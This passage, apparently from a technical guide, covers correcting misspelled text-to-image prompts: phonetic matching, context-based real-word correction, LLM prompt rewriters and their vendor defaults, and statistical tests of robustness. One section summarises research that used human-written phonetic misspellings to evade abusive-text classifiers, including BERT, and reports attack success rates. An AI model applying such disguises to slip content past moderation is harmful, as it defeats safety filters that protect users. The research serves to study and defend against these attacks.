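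*LipSpell* (2026) reports that Norvig's spelling corrector changes "semetary" to "secretary". Both "secretary" and "cemetery" are two edits away, and "secretary" is presumably more common in the text the program uses for word counts. The prompt "a foggy semetary at night" would become "a foggy secretary at night". The paper's own corrector, which combines similarity of sound, keyboard distance and word frequency, returns "cemetery". It also turns "aw fall" into "awful", an error that a dictionary check could miss because "aw" and "fall" are both words. On TOEFL-Spell, a collection of misspellings by learners of English, its top suggestion was right 77.3% of the time.

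The open-source spell-checker GNU Aspell uses Metaphone in a similar way. It collects words whose code is one or two edits from the typed word's code, then ranks them by both sound and spelling.

Another approach learns replacements of several letters at once. Jurafsky and Martin describe a model from 2000 that would score "fisikle" as a misspelling of "physical" by multiplying

p(f | ph) · p(i | y) · p(s | s) · p(i | i) · p(k | c) · p(le | al)

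Each factor is the probability, estimated from known misspellings, of typing the letters on the left in place of the correct ones on the right. The two words are six single-letter edits apart, but the model can still give the pair a high score because each replacement is common.

Phonetic keys also depend on the language. *How Important is 'Perfect' English for Machine Translation Prompts?* (2025) used a language model to imitate beginners who spell English words by the rules of their first language. For a Polish speaker, "Translate the following line" became "Translejt de following lajn". Soundex gives "lajn" the code L250 and "line" the code L500, so it does not match them. A product with many Polish users would need rules that treat "j" as a vowel sound in spellings like this.

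Matching words by sound may add little if the corrector already uses context. In *PERCORE* (2024), a study of Persian, adding Soundex to a context score improved the correction of non-words by only 1.2%.

### Phonetic spellings that people write on purpose

Some phonetic spellings are deliberate. Le, Lee and colleagues (*Perturbations in the Wild*, 2022) collected more than 600,000 spelling variants, such as "republikan" and "dirrrty", from 18 million sentences, mostly online comments and similar text. They grouped the variants with SOUNDEX++, a version of Soundex that treats a zero as an o and can keep the first two letters instead of one. When it keeps two letters, "red", "read" and "reed" still share a code, but "ride" and "rude" each have a different one.

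The researchers used the human-written variants to attack classifiers that detect abusive text, and compared the results with those of TextBugger, a program that generates misspellings by rule. After accents and homoglyphs had been normalised, both attacks succeeded about 81% of the time. Adding NeuSpell, a neural spelling corrector, reduced TextBugger's success rate to 66%, but the human-written variants still succeeded 74% of the time.

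Le and colleagues explain that NeuSpell learned from common misspellings and random letter changes, which cover only part of what people write. The attack tries many variants and needs only one that NeuSpell misses, so these figures don't mean that NeuSpell would miss 74% of phonetic spellings in ordinary prompts. Commenters may also have more reason to disguise a word than people describing a picture do.

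The human-written variants succeeded against a classifier that read only SOUNDEX++ codes in 2% to 15% of cases, compared with 71% to 82% against an ordinary BERT classifier. But when the attack could also use TextBugger's misspellings, its success rate rose as high as 92%, because many of those misspellings change the sound. A prompt corrector should therefore use phonetic keys alongside edit distance.

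Repeated letters are easier to handle. English words almost never contain the same letter three times in a row, so a program can shorten "darrrk" to "darrk" and "dark" and look up both.

The study doesn't help with errors like "read" for "red", because Le and colleagues treat homophones as a separate problem. A spell-checker can correct such errors only by using the surrounding words.

### Choosing the word that fits the sentence

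A corrector that ignored context ranked "across" slightly above "actress" as the correction for "acress". Jurafsky and Martin add the neighbouring words from the original sentence, "versatile acress whose". "Actress" and "across" are equally likely after "versatile", but "whose" is about 170 times as likely after "actress" as after "across". Here the word after the error identifies the right correction, so a program needs to score the whole sentence.

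Homophones and other real-word errors need an extra step, because the typed word might be right. A method from 1991 builds a list of alternative sentences by replacing one word at a time with a similar word. For the ball prompt, these would include "A red ball on green grass" and "A read ball on green glass". It then chooses the sentence W with the highest

P(W) · P(X | W)

P(W) is the probability that a language model assigns to the sentence W. P(X | W) is the probability that someone who meant W would type X. For an unchanged word, this probability is α, the share of words that people type correctly.

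Jurafsky and Martin apply the method to the phrase "two of thew", with α = 0.95. "Thew" is a rare word for muscular strength, so a dictionary may accept it.

| Intended word | Probability of typing "thew" | Probability after "two of" | Product × 10⁸ |
|---|---|---|---|
| the | 0.000007 | 0.48 | 333 |
| thew | 0.95 | 0.0000000995 | 9.45 |
| thaw | 0.001 | 0.00000021 | 0.02 |

"The" scores 35 times as high as "thew". The natural logarithm of 35 is about 3.6, well above the threshold of 1.1 that applies when a wrong change is three times as bad as a correct repair is good. The result depends on how often people make typos. If they mistyped fewer than about one word in 670, instead of one in 20, and the probability of each typo fell in proportion, the program would keep "thew".

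The same method can correct "a read ball" but wrongly change "a goat floating on a lake". This table uses invented probabilities to show how.

| Typed word | Intended word | Probability of typing it | Probability in this prompt | Product × 10⁶ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| read | read | 0.98 | 0.0000001 | 0.098 |
| read | red | 0.001 | 0.01 | 10 |
| goat | goat | 0.98 | 0.000002 | 2.0 |
| goat | boat | 0.0002 | 0.2 | 40 |

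"Red" scores about 100 times as high as "read" (a difference of 4.6 in the logarithm), and "boat" scores about 20 times as high as "goat" (3.0). Both differences pass the threshold, so "goat" is changed to "boat" even when the user wants a floating goat. Raising the threshold to 4 would keep "goat" and still correct "read", but it would leave "two of thew" uncorrected.

The calculation fails for the goat because floating boats appear far more often than floating goats in ordinary text, but people often use image models to see things that don't exist. A language model trained on real prompts should make this mistake less often, though it would still assign low probabilities to some deliberate combinations.

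### Finding the wrong word

In *Detection is the central problem in real-word spelling correction*, Wilcox-O'Hearn (2014) randomly replaced words in Wikipedia articles with other words one edit away. The test used a trigram model, an older kind of language model that predicts each word from the two before it. Given an original sentence and its altered version, the model picked the original 94.9% of the time.

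The results were much worse when the program had to identify the wrong words itself. The next table converts the published precision and recall into approximate word counts per 10,000 words. The "caution setting" is the probability the program assumes that a word is already right.

| Caution setting | Errors found out of 50 | Correct words flagged | Errors found out of 500 | Correct words flagged |
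|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 39 | 180 | 386 | 173 |
| 0.995 | 29 | 49 | 307 | 47 |
| 0.9995 | 21 | 13 | 212 | 12 |

As with non-words, a corrector is far more precise on text full of errors than in ordinary use. If 20 words in 1,000 are misspelled and 25% to 40% of those form real words, 10,000 words of prompts contain 50 to 80 real-word errors. This is close to the first case in the table, where even the most cautious setting is right only 61% of the time.

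Names again caused many of the false alarms. The program changed "Riddle" to "Middle", "Beatty" to "Beauty" and "Lucia" to "Lucian". It also kept changing "engines" to "engine" in an article about jet engines, although "engines" appeared there 79 times. Wilcox-O'Hearn suggests adapting the probabilities to recently used words. A single prompt is too short for this, but a program could use the same person's earlier prompts.

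Modern language models use far more context than trigram models, so they should correct real-word errors better, but there seems to be no current English benchmark that measures the improvement. *Automatic Real-word Error Correction in Persian Text* (2024) found an average of five one-edit replacements per Persian word in its tests, which gives an idea of how many alternatives a corrector has to reject.

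Chinese spelling errors are similar, because a wrong character is usually still a valid one. *Mixture of Small and Large Models for Chinese Spelling Check* (2025) reports that large language models generally correct such errors less well than small models trained for the task. It proposes combining them, because small models are more precise and adapt better to specific subjects, while large ones produce more fluent text.

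*Phun-Bench* (2026) tested language models on Chinese homophones. When a sentence contained a pun, every model found the odd word more than 90% of the time, but the models were much worse at recovering the word it sounded like. People scored nearly 100% on that second task. The results suggest that noticing an odd word is now easier for models than recovering the word it sounds like, at least when the sentence contains an odd word. They don't show how often a model would flag a phrase such as "a floating goat" in an image prompt.

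A safer option for prompts is to check only a fixed list of commonly confused words, which leaves fewer chances for false alarms. Jurafsky and Martin note that classifiers trained on particular pairs, such as "peace" and "piece", can be very accurate. For image prompts, the list might include "red" and "read", "deer" and "dear", and "flower" and "flour". "A dear in a forest" has one likely reading, so automatic correction may be reasonable. "A bag of flower" is less certain because the user could want a bag of petals, so it is better to suggest the correction than to apply it automatically.

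### Spoken prompts

Dictating a prompt avoids typing errors but can introduce speech recognition errors. These are usually real words, so a dictionary check catches few of them. For example, a recogniser could transcribe "red ball" as "read ball", and the user might not notice.

A phonetic key can suggest the intended word only if the speech recogniser got the sound roughly right. *Phoneme-Guided Initialization for LLM-based Speech Recognition* (2026) measured what share of the substitutions in Mandarin and Japanese were homophones, which have the right sound but the wrong characters. Training that first taught the model to convert sounds into writing raised this share in all fifteen comparisons, so a phonetic key could help clean up a larger share of the remaining errors.

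Language models can also repair speech transcripts, but they tend to choose a plausible meaning and ignore the sound. *LLM-based Generative Error Correction for Rare Words with Synthetic Data* (2025) proposes giving the language model several of the recogniser's candidate transcripts and a simple spelling of the pronunciation. A developer can likewise keep the recogniser's alternatives. If "red ball" was the second candidate, that is much better evidence for correcting "read ball" than the text alone.

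These studies concern speech in general, not image prompts. Names of artists and invented characters could be especially hard to transcribe, because the recogniser's training data may contain few examples of them.

### When the prompt doesn't contain the answer

Some errors leave too little information for any program to repair reliably. Suppose a user types "a bll on green grass", and the intended word is "ball" with probability 0.7 and "bell", "bull" or "bill" with probability 0.1 each. The best a program can do is always choose "ball", which is right 70% of the time.

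To see why, let q(c) be the probability that the program chooses word c, and P(c | x) the probability that c is what the user meant, given everything the program knows, x. Its expected accuracy is

Σ q(c) · P(c | x) ≤ max P(c | x)

The left side is a weighted average of 0.7, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.1, so it can't be greater than 0.7. Choosing words at random in proportion to their probabilities would give only 0.49 + 0.01 + 0.01 + 0.01, or 52%.

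The available context limits how accurately a program can correct a typo. The phrase "A bll grazing on green grass" makes "bull" much more likely, and so would an earlier prompt about a farm. A better language model can use these clues more effectively, but even a larger model can't supply clues that are missing.

Real-word errors have the same limit. "A red bell on green grass" is a sensible prompt, even if the user meant "ball". If nine out of ten people who type it want a bell, the best policy is to leave the prompt unchanged, even though the tenth person will get the wrong picture.

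The program can get the missing information by asking the user. For "bll", the answer to "Did you mean ball?" will be yes 70% of the time. If the answer is no, the program can guess among the other three words and be right a third of the time, which brings its overall accuracy to 80%. Listing all four words would bring it to 100%, provided the user picks the right one. A service that normally makes four pictures per prompt could instead draw one for each word and let the user choose, although three of the four would be wasted.

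## Rewriting the prompt with a language model

A large language model can fix typos, homophones and grammar in one pass, without a dictionary or a table of sound codes, but it can also change anything else in the prompt. Developers use it for two jobs that are easy to confuse. Minimal correction fixes only the errors. Expansion adds details the user didn't mention, such as lighting or a background, to get a better picture.

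The prompt in this table contains a homophone ("read"), a typo ("bakrey") and the name of a shop that misspells it on purpose.

| Version | Text |
|---|---|
| As typed | A read bicycle outside a bakrey called "Kwik Krumbs" |
| Minimal correction | A red bicycle outside a bakery called "Kwik Krumbs" |
| Over-correction | A red bicycle outside a bakery called "Quick Crumbs" |
| Expansion | A red vintage bicycle with a wicker basket leans against a small brick bakery in soft morning light. A hand-painted sign above the door reads "Kwik Krumbs". |

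Minimal correction changes two of the nine words, so a person can check it at a glance. The expansion makes the same two repairs but also adds that the bicycle is old and has a basket. Someone who wanted a child's bicycle outside a modern shop would get the wrong image, even though all the words except those in the shop's name are now spelled correctly.

### Asking for corrections only

Liu, Ma and colleagues built a system called TARA, which rewrites a prompt after looking at a first picture. They describe it in Liu, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *One Rewrite to Fix Them All?*, and their instructions to the language model are a good starting point for minimal correction. The model has to "fix ONLY the issues listed below", keep everything that is already correct and add no new objects. A version for misspelled prompts could be:

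> Correct only spelling mistakes and words that are clearly wrong in context. Leave names, invented words, numbers and text in quotation marks exactly as they are. If you are unsure about a word, leave it alone. Return a list of replacements, not a new prompt.

The last sentence gives the program more control. For the bicycle prompt, the list should have two entries, "read" to "red" and "bakrey" to "bakery". The program makes these changes itself, so words that aren't on the list stay as typed. It can also reject a single entry, for example if the replacement would change protected text or is too uncertain under the decision rule for spelling correctors.

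Instructing a language model to limit its changes doesn't guarantee that it will. Liu and colleagues tested a prompt that asked for "few white color flowers" with a few leaves in the background. The rewritten prompt asked for exactly two flowers and exactly five leaves, numbers the user had never given, and the automatic score for the picture rose from 0.67 to 1.00.

It isn't clear how often current language models make such changes when asked only to correct spelling. Their lower precision in Chinese spelling correction suggests they change correct text more often than small specialised models do, but no one seems to have measured this for image prompts.

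A language model has one advantage over the simpler tools in protecting lettering: it can identify the text even without quotation marks. Another prompt in the TARA experiments specified vines in the shape of the text *knowledge is power*, without quotation marks, so a rule that looks only for quotation marks would have missed the phrase. The rewritten version put it in quotation marks and specified large, legible letters.

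### What image services do by default

Some image services expand prompts automatically. The idea of expanding a prompt to match detailed training captions comes from OpenAI's 2023 paper on DALL-E 3, *Improving Image Generation with Better Captions*. OpenAI trained the model largely on long, machine-written descriptions of images. Users' prompts are typically much shorter, so a language model added detail to make them more like those descriptions. This step was not intended to correct spelling.

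Microsoft offered DALL-E 3 through its Azure cloud service until March 2026. According to Microsoft's *Prompt transformation*, the service always rewrote the prompt and returned the new version, and developers could not turn the rewriting off. In Microsoft's example, a request for a watercolour of the Seattle skyline gained a setting sun, a view of Puget Sound and a snow-covered Mount Rainier. The rewriting also deliberately changed some requests by adding safety guidance meant to discourage pictures of public figures and copyrighted characters, among other things.

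The next table shows how newer services handle rewriting, based on OpenAI's documentation, Google's *Use prompt rewriter* and Black Forest Labs' *Generate or edit an image with FLUX.2 [pro] (preview)*.

| Service | On by default? | Does the user get the new prompt? | Can developers turn it off? |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, Responses API | yes | yes, in the field `revised_prompt` | no such option among the tool's settings |
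| OpenAI, Image API with GPT Image models | unclear | no | unclear |
| Google, Imagen 3 and 4 | yes | only if the original has fewer than 30 words | yes, with `enhancePrompt` set to false |
| Black Forest Labs, FLUX.2 [pro] and [max] | yes | unclear | yes, with `disable_pup` set to true |

In OpenAI's Responses API, a general language model receives the request, revises the prompt and passes it to an image model. In OpenAI's example, the request is for "gray tabby cat hugging an otter with an orange scarf". The revised prompt adds the missing "a" before "gray", makes both animals cute and friendly, and gives the scarf to the otter, although the original could also mean that the cat wears it. A rewriter can therefore correct an error, resolve an ambiguity and choose a style in one step, without identifying which change is which.

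Developers who use the Image API choose the image model directly, and OpenAI's *Image generation* recommends this API for making a single image from one prompt. According to OpenAI's *Images*, the API reference, GPT Image models don't return a revised prompt, but the service could still rewrite the prompt internally.

Google cautions that turning off its rewriter may reduce image quality and how well the image matches the prompt. But in an earlier version of the same page, Google warned that expanding complex prompts could give poor results with Imagen 4 Fast, and advised developers to turn the rewriter off in that case. Expansion probably helps short prompts more than detailed ones.

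Google is also retiring Imagen. Its *Migrate from Imagen to a Gemini Image model ("Nano Banana")* gives August 17, 2026 as the earliest shutdown date for all Imagen models. APIYI, a company that resells access to the replacement models, quotes Google as saying that Gemini 3 image models "think" before they answer, that developers can't turn this off, and that the process includes drawing test images. Developers who switch to these models can't assume that the old `enhancePrompt` setting has an equivalent.

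People who run an open model themselves have more control. According to Hugging Face's *Diffusers documentation*, the software for FLUX.2 [dev] expands a prompt only if the developer sets a temperature, which controls how randomly the language model chooses words. The recommended value of 0.15 is low and should keep the results fairly similar from run to run.

A service's rewriter may change a shop's name from "Kwik Krumbs" to "Quick Crumbs" even if the cleaning step preserved it. If the service returns its revised prompt, the program can check the name there too. Otherwise, turning off the rewriter is safer. None of the three companies presents its rewriter as a spelling corrector, so developers shouldn't rely on it to fix typos.

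### Revising the prompt after a first picture

A language model that can also read pictures may notice problems that aren't visible in the text. It can compare the first picture with the prompt, revise the wording and ask for another picture. Khan, Jain and colleagues (2025), in *Test-time Prompt Refinement for Text-to-Image Models*, tested a simple version of this called TIR:

1. Generate a picture from the original prompt.
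2. Give a language model the picture, the original prompt and all earlier revisions with their feedback.
3. Have it identify what is missing or wrong and write a more detailed prompt.
4. Generate a new picture from this prompt, then repeat steps 2 and 3 with the new picture.

The researchers used OpenAI's GPT-4o as the language model and stopped after three revisions because further revisions helped little. They tested the method on GenEval, a set of 553 prompts about objects, numbers, colours and positions, and on 320 prompts built from the templates of another benchmark, LLM-Grounded Diffusion. The table gives the percentage of correct pictures, averaged over the categories in each test.

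| Test | Image model | Original prompt | After three revisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| GenEval | FLUX.1 [dev] | 64.9 | 71.3 |
| GenEval | DALL-E 3 | 60.4 | 68.0 |
| LLM-Grounded Diffusion | Stable Diffusion 1.5 | 38.8 | 54.0 |
| LLM-Grounded Diffusion | Stable Diffusion 2.1 | 39.5 | 50.5 |
| LLM-Grounded Diffusion | FLUX.1 [dev] | 56.7 | 69.6 |
| LLM-Grounded Diffusion | DALL-E 3 | 57.5 | 69.2 |

The results behind these averages vary widely by model and type of prompt. Accuracy on prompts that ask for a scene without a particular object rose from 10% to 55% with FLUX.1, while accuracy on colours and other attributes fell from 42% to 30% with Stable Diffusion 1.5. The DALL-E 3 results may also understate the effect of rewriting, because a service like Azure's would already have expanded the "original" prompt.

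TIR always returns the last picture, even if an earlier one was better, and mistakes in the revisions can accumulate. One prompt asked for an oil painting of a couple caught in the rain without umbrellas. The first revision added a vintage car in the background. The third correctly removed a remaining umbrella, but it also included an instruction to make the car more prominent. The language model was now treating a detail it had added itself as part of the request. OpenAI's *GPT Image 2.5 prompting guide* advises people who revise prompts by hand to state what must stay the same and refine one thing at a time. An automatic loop could follow the same rule.

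TARA is more cautious. It starts with a list of yes-or-no questions about the prompt, such as "Is there a bicycle?" and "Is the bicycle red?", and has a model answer them from the first picture. The score is the share of questions with the right answer. If there is no bicycle, the question about its colour also counts as failed. The system sorts the failures into eight types, including missing objects, wrong numbers and illegible text, and uses different repair instructions for each. For a wrong number, for example, it writes the number as both a word and a digit and specifies clearly separated objects.

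A language model then drafts several new versions of the prompt, including one that only appends short phrases to the original, and combines them into one. TARA generates a single new picture from the result and keeps it only if

s(new picture) > s(first picture)

where s is the score. Otherwise it returns the first picture and the original prompt. Depending on the type of failure, the system kept the new picture in only 22.5% to 29.7% of cases. Most attempted repairs thus failed to improve the score, which shows how useful it is to be able to go back.

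Liu and colleagues compared TARA with five other rewriters on four image models: Stable Diffusion 1.5 and 2.1, FLUX and Janus-Pro. This table shows the average results across the four models. Faithfulness is the percentage of questions answered correctly on the DSG benchmark, and the aesthetic score is an automatic estimate of how attractive the images are.

| Method | Faithfulness | Aesthetic score | Seconds per prompt |
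|---|---|---|---|
| Original prompt | 68.3 | 5.51 | 13.7 |
| BeautifulPrompt | 42.2 | 6.20 | 25.6 |
| TIPO | 58.9 | 5.66 | 25.3 |
| NeuroPrompts | 62.4 | 6.23 | 28.1 |
| Promptist | 64.6 | 6.06 | 28.0 |
| VisualPrompter | 70.8 | 5.48 | 20.0 |
| TARA | 76.4 | 5.50 | 16.0 |

The four text-only rewriters, including BeautifulPrompt and Promptist, made the images more attractive but less faithful to the user's request. BeautifulPrompt lowered faithfulness by 26 points. A developer who judged rewriters only by how good the images look would pick some of the worst at preserving what the user asked for.

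TARA's lead is real but probably smaller than the table shows. The same model chooses which picture to keep and scores its faithfulness, and keeping the higher of two scores raises the average even when the second picture scores higher only by chance. When four other models judged the final pictures, TARA's average lead over VisualPrompter on DSG and a second benchmark shrank from 4.1 points to between 2.4 and 3.2. In a comparison of 100 cases, people judged TARA's pictures more faithful than the originals 62% of the time and less faithful 18% of the time with Stable Diffusion 1.5. With FLUX, the figures were 58% and 20%.

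The timings are less reliable. When the first picture needed no repair, TARA took about ten seconds to generate and check it, yet generating a picture without any check supposedly took 13.7 seconds on average.

Neither study reports a separate result for misspelled prompts. Khan and colleagues also tested TIR on DrawBench, which has a category of misspellings. Human raters found a 25% improvement in how well DALL-E 3's pictures matched the prompts, but the paper gives no figure for that category alone. Some of TARA's test prompts come from DiffusionDB and may contain users' typos, but none of its eight repair types concerns errors in the prompt itself. The results show that rewriting can help an image model follow a prompt, but they don't show whether it recovers what a user meant to type.

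Looking at the picture may still help with some typos. If "a rde ball" produces a blue ball, a language model that interprets "rde" as "red" will detect the mismatch. But if the user typed "bell" instead of "ball", a picture of a bell matches the prompt, so neither system would find a mismatch to correct. TARA has the further weakness that a real product would have to write its questions from whatever the user typed, including the errors, whereas in the experiments the questions came with the benchmarks.

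### Checking what the language model changed

Most problems with rewriting are easy to detect if the program still has the original prompt.

| Problem | Example | Check |
|---|---|---|
| changed intent | a laptop on top of a teddy bear moves to the bear's lap | limit the number of changed words, or show the change |
| invented word replaced | "catterfly" becomes "butterfly" | suggest changes to unknown words instead of making them |
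| lettering changed or lost | "Kwik Krumbs" becomes "Quick Crumbs" | compare protected text before and after |
| different result each time | one request gives two different prompts | save the rewritten prompt and reuse it |
| delay and cost | TIR generates four pictures for each prompt | set a time limit and a maximum number of pictures |

The program should check that each protected piece of text appears in the new prompt as often as in the old one, with identical capital letters and punctuation. If anything is missing, it should discard the whole rewrite and use the prompt from the earlier cleaning stages. It could also ask the language model to try again, but this adds delay and may fail in the same way.

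A limit on changed words works well for minimal correction. For example, the program could reject any result that changes more than a quarter of the words, which would allow two changes in the nine-word bicycle prompt and six in a typical 26-word prompt from DiffusionDB. The program should also reject most added words, since correcting a typo rarely requires any. The limit can't catch a single bad substitution, such as "boat" for "goat", so the program still has to assess each replacement in context.

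Expansion changes far too many words for such a limit. A program can check that the new prompt keeps the original objects, colours and numbers, and the "without" in "without umbrellas". This wouldn't catch the teddy bear example from the TIR experiments, because the laptop and the bear both remain. Showing the new prompt to the user is more reliable, provided it is short enough to read. In Google's documentation, an 18-word request for a raccoon in the style of Van Gogh becomes more than 100 words. Few people would check that much text for every picture, and it would also exceed Stable Diffusion's 77-token window. For minimal correction, it is enough to highlight the two changed words and offer a button to undo them.

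The rewrites also vary. In the raccoon example, a single request for two pictures produced two rewrites, one with a tuxedo and the other with a black jacket. If a user likes one of the pictures and wants to change only the hat, the program needs the exact prompt that produced it. A low temperature makes the rewrites more alike, but they can still change if the provider updates the language model, so saving the prompt is safer.

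The computation a method needs depends mainly on how many pictures it generates. TIR needs four per prompt and TARA an average of 1.64, while minimal correction needs only one, plus a call to the language model. A developer can hide the delay of that call by starting to generate the picture from the typed prompt at the same time, and restarting only if the language model corrects the prompt. If one prompt in eight needed a correction, as in the *PromptSet* estimate for language-model prompts, this would take at most 1.125 pictures per prompt on average.

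## Testing whether the cleaning works

Testing a cleaning step requires misspelled prompts, to count the errors it misses, and correct prompts, to count how many it damages. It also requires images generated from the cleaned prompts, because some of the remaining errors will be harmless.

### Setting up the test

A developer can start with a few hundred prompts from the product's own logs, correct them by hand and put one error into a copy of each. Running both versions through the cleaner gives four texts per prompt.

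| Text | Example | Use in the test |
|---|---|---|
| correct prompt | a mural by Giger | reference for all comparisons |
| correct prompt after cleaning | a mural by tiger | shows whether the cleaner damages correct text |
| misspelled prompt | a murl by Giger | shows the harm without cleaning |
| misspelled prompt after cleaning | a mural by tiger | shows what is still wrong |

In this example the cleaner corrects "murl" to "mural" but makes the prompt worse. A test that checked only the spelling correction would count this as a success.

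A developer can count the errors repaired and the correct prompts damaged from the text alone. Pictures are needed only when the cleaned prompt and the correct one produce different token IDs. If the cleaner fully restores 240 of 300 misspelled prompts, 60 are left to examine. With 15 pictures from the correct version of each prompt and 15 from the cleaned version, the test takes 1,800 pictures instead of the 9,000 needed for all 300.

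These pictures show how much harm remains, but not how much the cleaner prevented. Repairing a typo that the model would have ignored restores nothing. To measure the benefit, the developer also has to generate pictures from the misspelled prompts, or at least from a random sample of them. The share of the lost CLIP score that cleaning recovers is

(cleaned − misspelled) / (correct − misspelled)

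If the average scores are 29 for the correct prompts, 25 for the misspelled ones and 28 after cleaning, the cleaner has recovered 75% of the loss. This ratio is useless when the typos barely lower the score, because it divides one chance difference by another. It also hides rare failures. Counting the prompts whose pictures got worse avoids both problems, but requires a rule for deciding when a batch of pictures is worse.

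### How ProTIP decides whether an error did harm

The most careful published rule of this kind, in *ProTIP*, estimates how likely a random typo is to spoil the pictures for a given prompt. The typos come from five operations in TextAttack, a software library for testing language systems. The published examples all start from the prompt "A white dog plays with a red ball on the green grass".

| Operation | Result |
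|---|---|
| insert a letter | a white daog |
| substitute a letter | a rad ball |
| swap two letters | green garss |
| delete a letter | a red bll |
| hit a neighbouring key | a whote dog |

At a perturbation rate of 10%, about one word in this prompt contains an error. Even this simple procedure produces some errors that a dictionary check would miss, such as "rad", which is a real word.

ProTIP discards a misspelled prompt if its CLIP text vector is too far from that of the original. The filter is meant to exclude errors that change the meaning, such as "bell" for "ball". But Stable Diffusion 1.5 also encodes prompts with CLIP, so the filter may also remove some of the most harmful typos. Someone who types "bell" by mistake still wants a ball, so a test of a cleaning step should keep such errors.

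The robustness of a prompt is then

R = Σ I(x′) · Pr(x′)

where Pr(x′) is the probability that the random process produces the misspelled prompt x′, and I(x′) is 1 if the error does no detectable harm and 0 if it does. An R of 0.9 means that nine random errors in ten are harmless.

To determine I(x′), ProTIP generates pictures from both prompts and scores them all against the correct text. It uses a one-sided test, so only a lower score for the misspelled prompt counts as harm. An error that changes the dog's breed without lowering the CLIP score therefore counts as harmless.

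Generating pictures is slow, so the test runs in up to five stages, each with about 12 pictures per prompt, and can stop after any stage. The next table converts the published thresholds into CLIP points, assuming scores vary by about three points from picture to picture.

| Pictures per prompt so far | Harmful if the average drop exceeds | Harmless if the average drop is below |
|---|---|---|
| 12 | 2.9 | −0.2 |
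| 24 | 1.9 | 0.4 |
| 36 | 1.5 | 0.7 |
| 48 | 1.3 | 0.9 |
| 60 | 1.2 | 1.2 |

After 12 pictures, only a large drop in score is convincing evidence that an error does harm, and an error counts as harmless only if the misspelled prompt has scored slightly higher than the correct one. The two thresholds move closer together as more pictures are scored. A harmless error should take about 23 pictures per prompt on average, compared with 38 for an equally strong test with only one analysis.

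The test can also misclassify up to 5% of harmless errors as harmful, so a model unaffected by typos could score as low as 0.95. It has a 70% chance of detecting a drop of half a standard deviation, or about 1.5 points, and a lower chance of detecting smaller drops. Missed drops raise the score, so the estimate can be much too favourable for a fragile model. For example, if half of all errors cause a drop of exactly half a standard deviation and the other half have no effect, the true R is 0.5, but the expected result is about 0.5 × 0.95 + 0.5 × 0.30, or 0.63.

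A finding of "no significant difference" is also easy to obtain by generating too few pictures. With a single batch of 12 per prompt and an ordinary test, the chance of noticing a 1.5-point drop is only about 30%. For accepting a cleaning step, it is safer to require evidence that any drop is smaller than some limit L:

(m − m′) + t · √((s² + s′²) / N) < L

m and m′ are the average scores of the correct and the cleaned prompt, s and s′ are their standard deviations, N is the number of pictures per prompt, and t is about 1.66 when N is 60. With 60 pictures and standard deviations of three points, the second term is 0.9, so an observed drop of less than 0.6 rules out a true drop of 1.5 points with 95% confidence. With 15 pictures the second term is almost 1.9, so the cleaned prompt would have to score higher than the correct one to pass.

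### What ProTIP found

The researchers used captions from MS-COCO to test Stable Diffusion 1.4, Stable Diffusion 1.5 and SDXL-Turbo, a faster relative of SDXL. They left out commercial models such as DALL-E 3 because the method needs so many pictures.

For one prompt on Stable Diffusion 1.5, 347 of 400 random errors were harmless at a perturbation rate of 10%, which gives an R of 0.87. The first stage cleared 246 of those 347 (71%), although the test's design predicts only about 44% for errors that have no effect. One possible explanation is that every comparison used the same clean pictures and the first batch happened to score low. A developer who reuses clean pictures to save time should generate a large batch, because a batch that happens to score high or low biases all the results for that prompt in the same direction.

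*ProTIP* gives averages for 36 prompts, but only for errors that the test settled before its final stage. If each prompt again had 400 errors, we can calculate a range for R from these averages. The lower end assumes that all the undecided errors were harmful, and the upper end assumes that they were all harmless.

| Model | Perturbation rate | Harmful | Harmless | Undecided before the final stage | R |
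|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.5 | 10% | 103 | 266 | 31 | 0.67–0.74 |
| Stable Diffusion 1.5 | 20% | 163 | 206 | 31 | 0.52–0.59 |
| Stable Diffusion 1.4 | 10% | 108 | 254 | 38 | 0.64–0.73 |
| SDXL-Turbo | 10% | 112 | 262 | 26 | 0.66–0.72 |

On these older models, misspelling about one word in ten appeared to do harm in roughly a quarter to a third of cases, though some of these were false alarms. Results varied widely between prompts. In the first row, the number of errors flagged at the first stage averaged 47, with a standard deviation of 32. The differences between the three models at the 10% rate are small by comparison.

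The researchers then repeated the measurement with Autocorrect, pyspellchecker or Gramformer correcting the prompts before they reached the image model. All three seemed to help on an example prompt, and Autocorrect did best both there and over the full set of 36 prompts. The results appear only as plots, without exact figures for how many pictures each tool saved or how certain the ranking is. A perfect corrector would bring R to at least about 0.95, since only the test's false alarms would remain.

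The experiment suited dictionary correctors because photo captions consist mostly of common words and the errors were single-letter slips, which these tools are designed to catch. The researchers didn't test glyph or phonetic errors, and they don't report what the tools did to prompts that were already correct. Autocorrect's lead is a reason to try it first on ordinary typos, but it is weak evidence of how well it would handle prompts full of artists' names.

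Even so, this is direct evidence that off-the-shelf correction can protect an image model. Zhang and colleagues overlooked it when they reported finding no work on defending against such prompts and called the problem open. They may have searched for methods designed as defences, whereas *ProTIP* is mainly about measurement and uses the correctors to demonstrate it. Their broader complaint that the problem had received little attention was fair.

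### How much a sample of errors can prove

Suppose a developer tests 100 random errors with the cleaner in place and finds 95 harmless. The true share could be lower, because another 100 errors would give a different count. Hoeffding's inequality limits how far the observed share is likely to be from the true one:

ε = √(ln(2/σ) / (2n))

Here n is the number of errors and σ is the accepted risk of being wrong. For 100 errors and 95% confidence, ln(2/0.05) is 3.69, and the square root of 3.69/200 is 0.136. The developer can therefore claim that at least 0.95 − 0.136, or about 81%, of such errors are harmless.

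This figure is cautious because Hoeffding's inequality applies to any bounded quantity and doesn't use the fact that each result here is either yes or no. The exact binomial interval, which most statistics packages can calculate, gives a lower limit of about 89% for the same data.

Both methods require the developer to choose n in advance. Checking the result after every error and stopping as soon as it looks good enough makes a pass by chance more likely. In *Adaptive Concentration Inequalities for Sequential Decision Problems*, Zhao, Zhou and colleagues (2016) simulated 1,000 random sequences. About a quarter crossed the 95% Hoeffding limit at some point in the first 100,000 steps, although no more than 5% should be beyond it at any single step.

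Zhao and colleagues derived a wider margin that holds no matter when the sampling stops. *ProTIP* uses it in this form:

ε = √([0.6 · log(log₁.₁ n + 1) + log(24/σ) / 1.8] / n)

After each new error, ProTIP subtracts ε from the share of harmless errors so far. It records a pass if the result reaches a target such as 0.8, and a fail if it uses up its allowed number of errors first.

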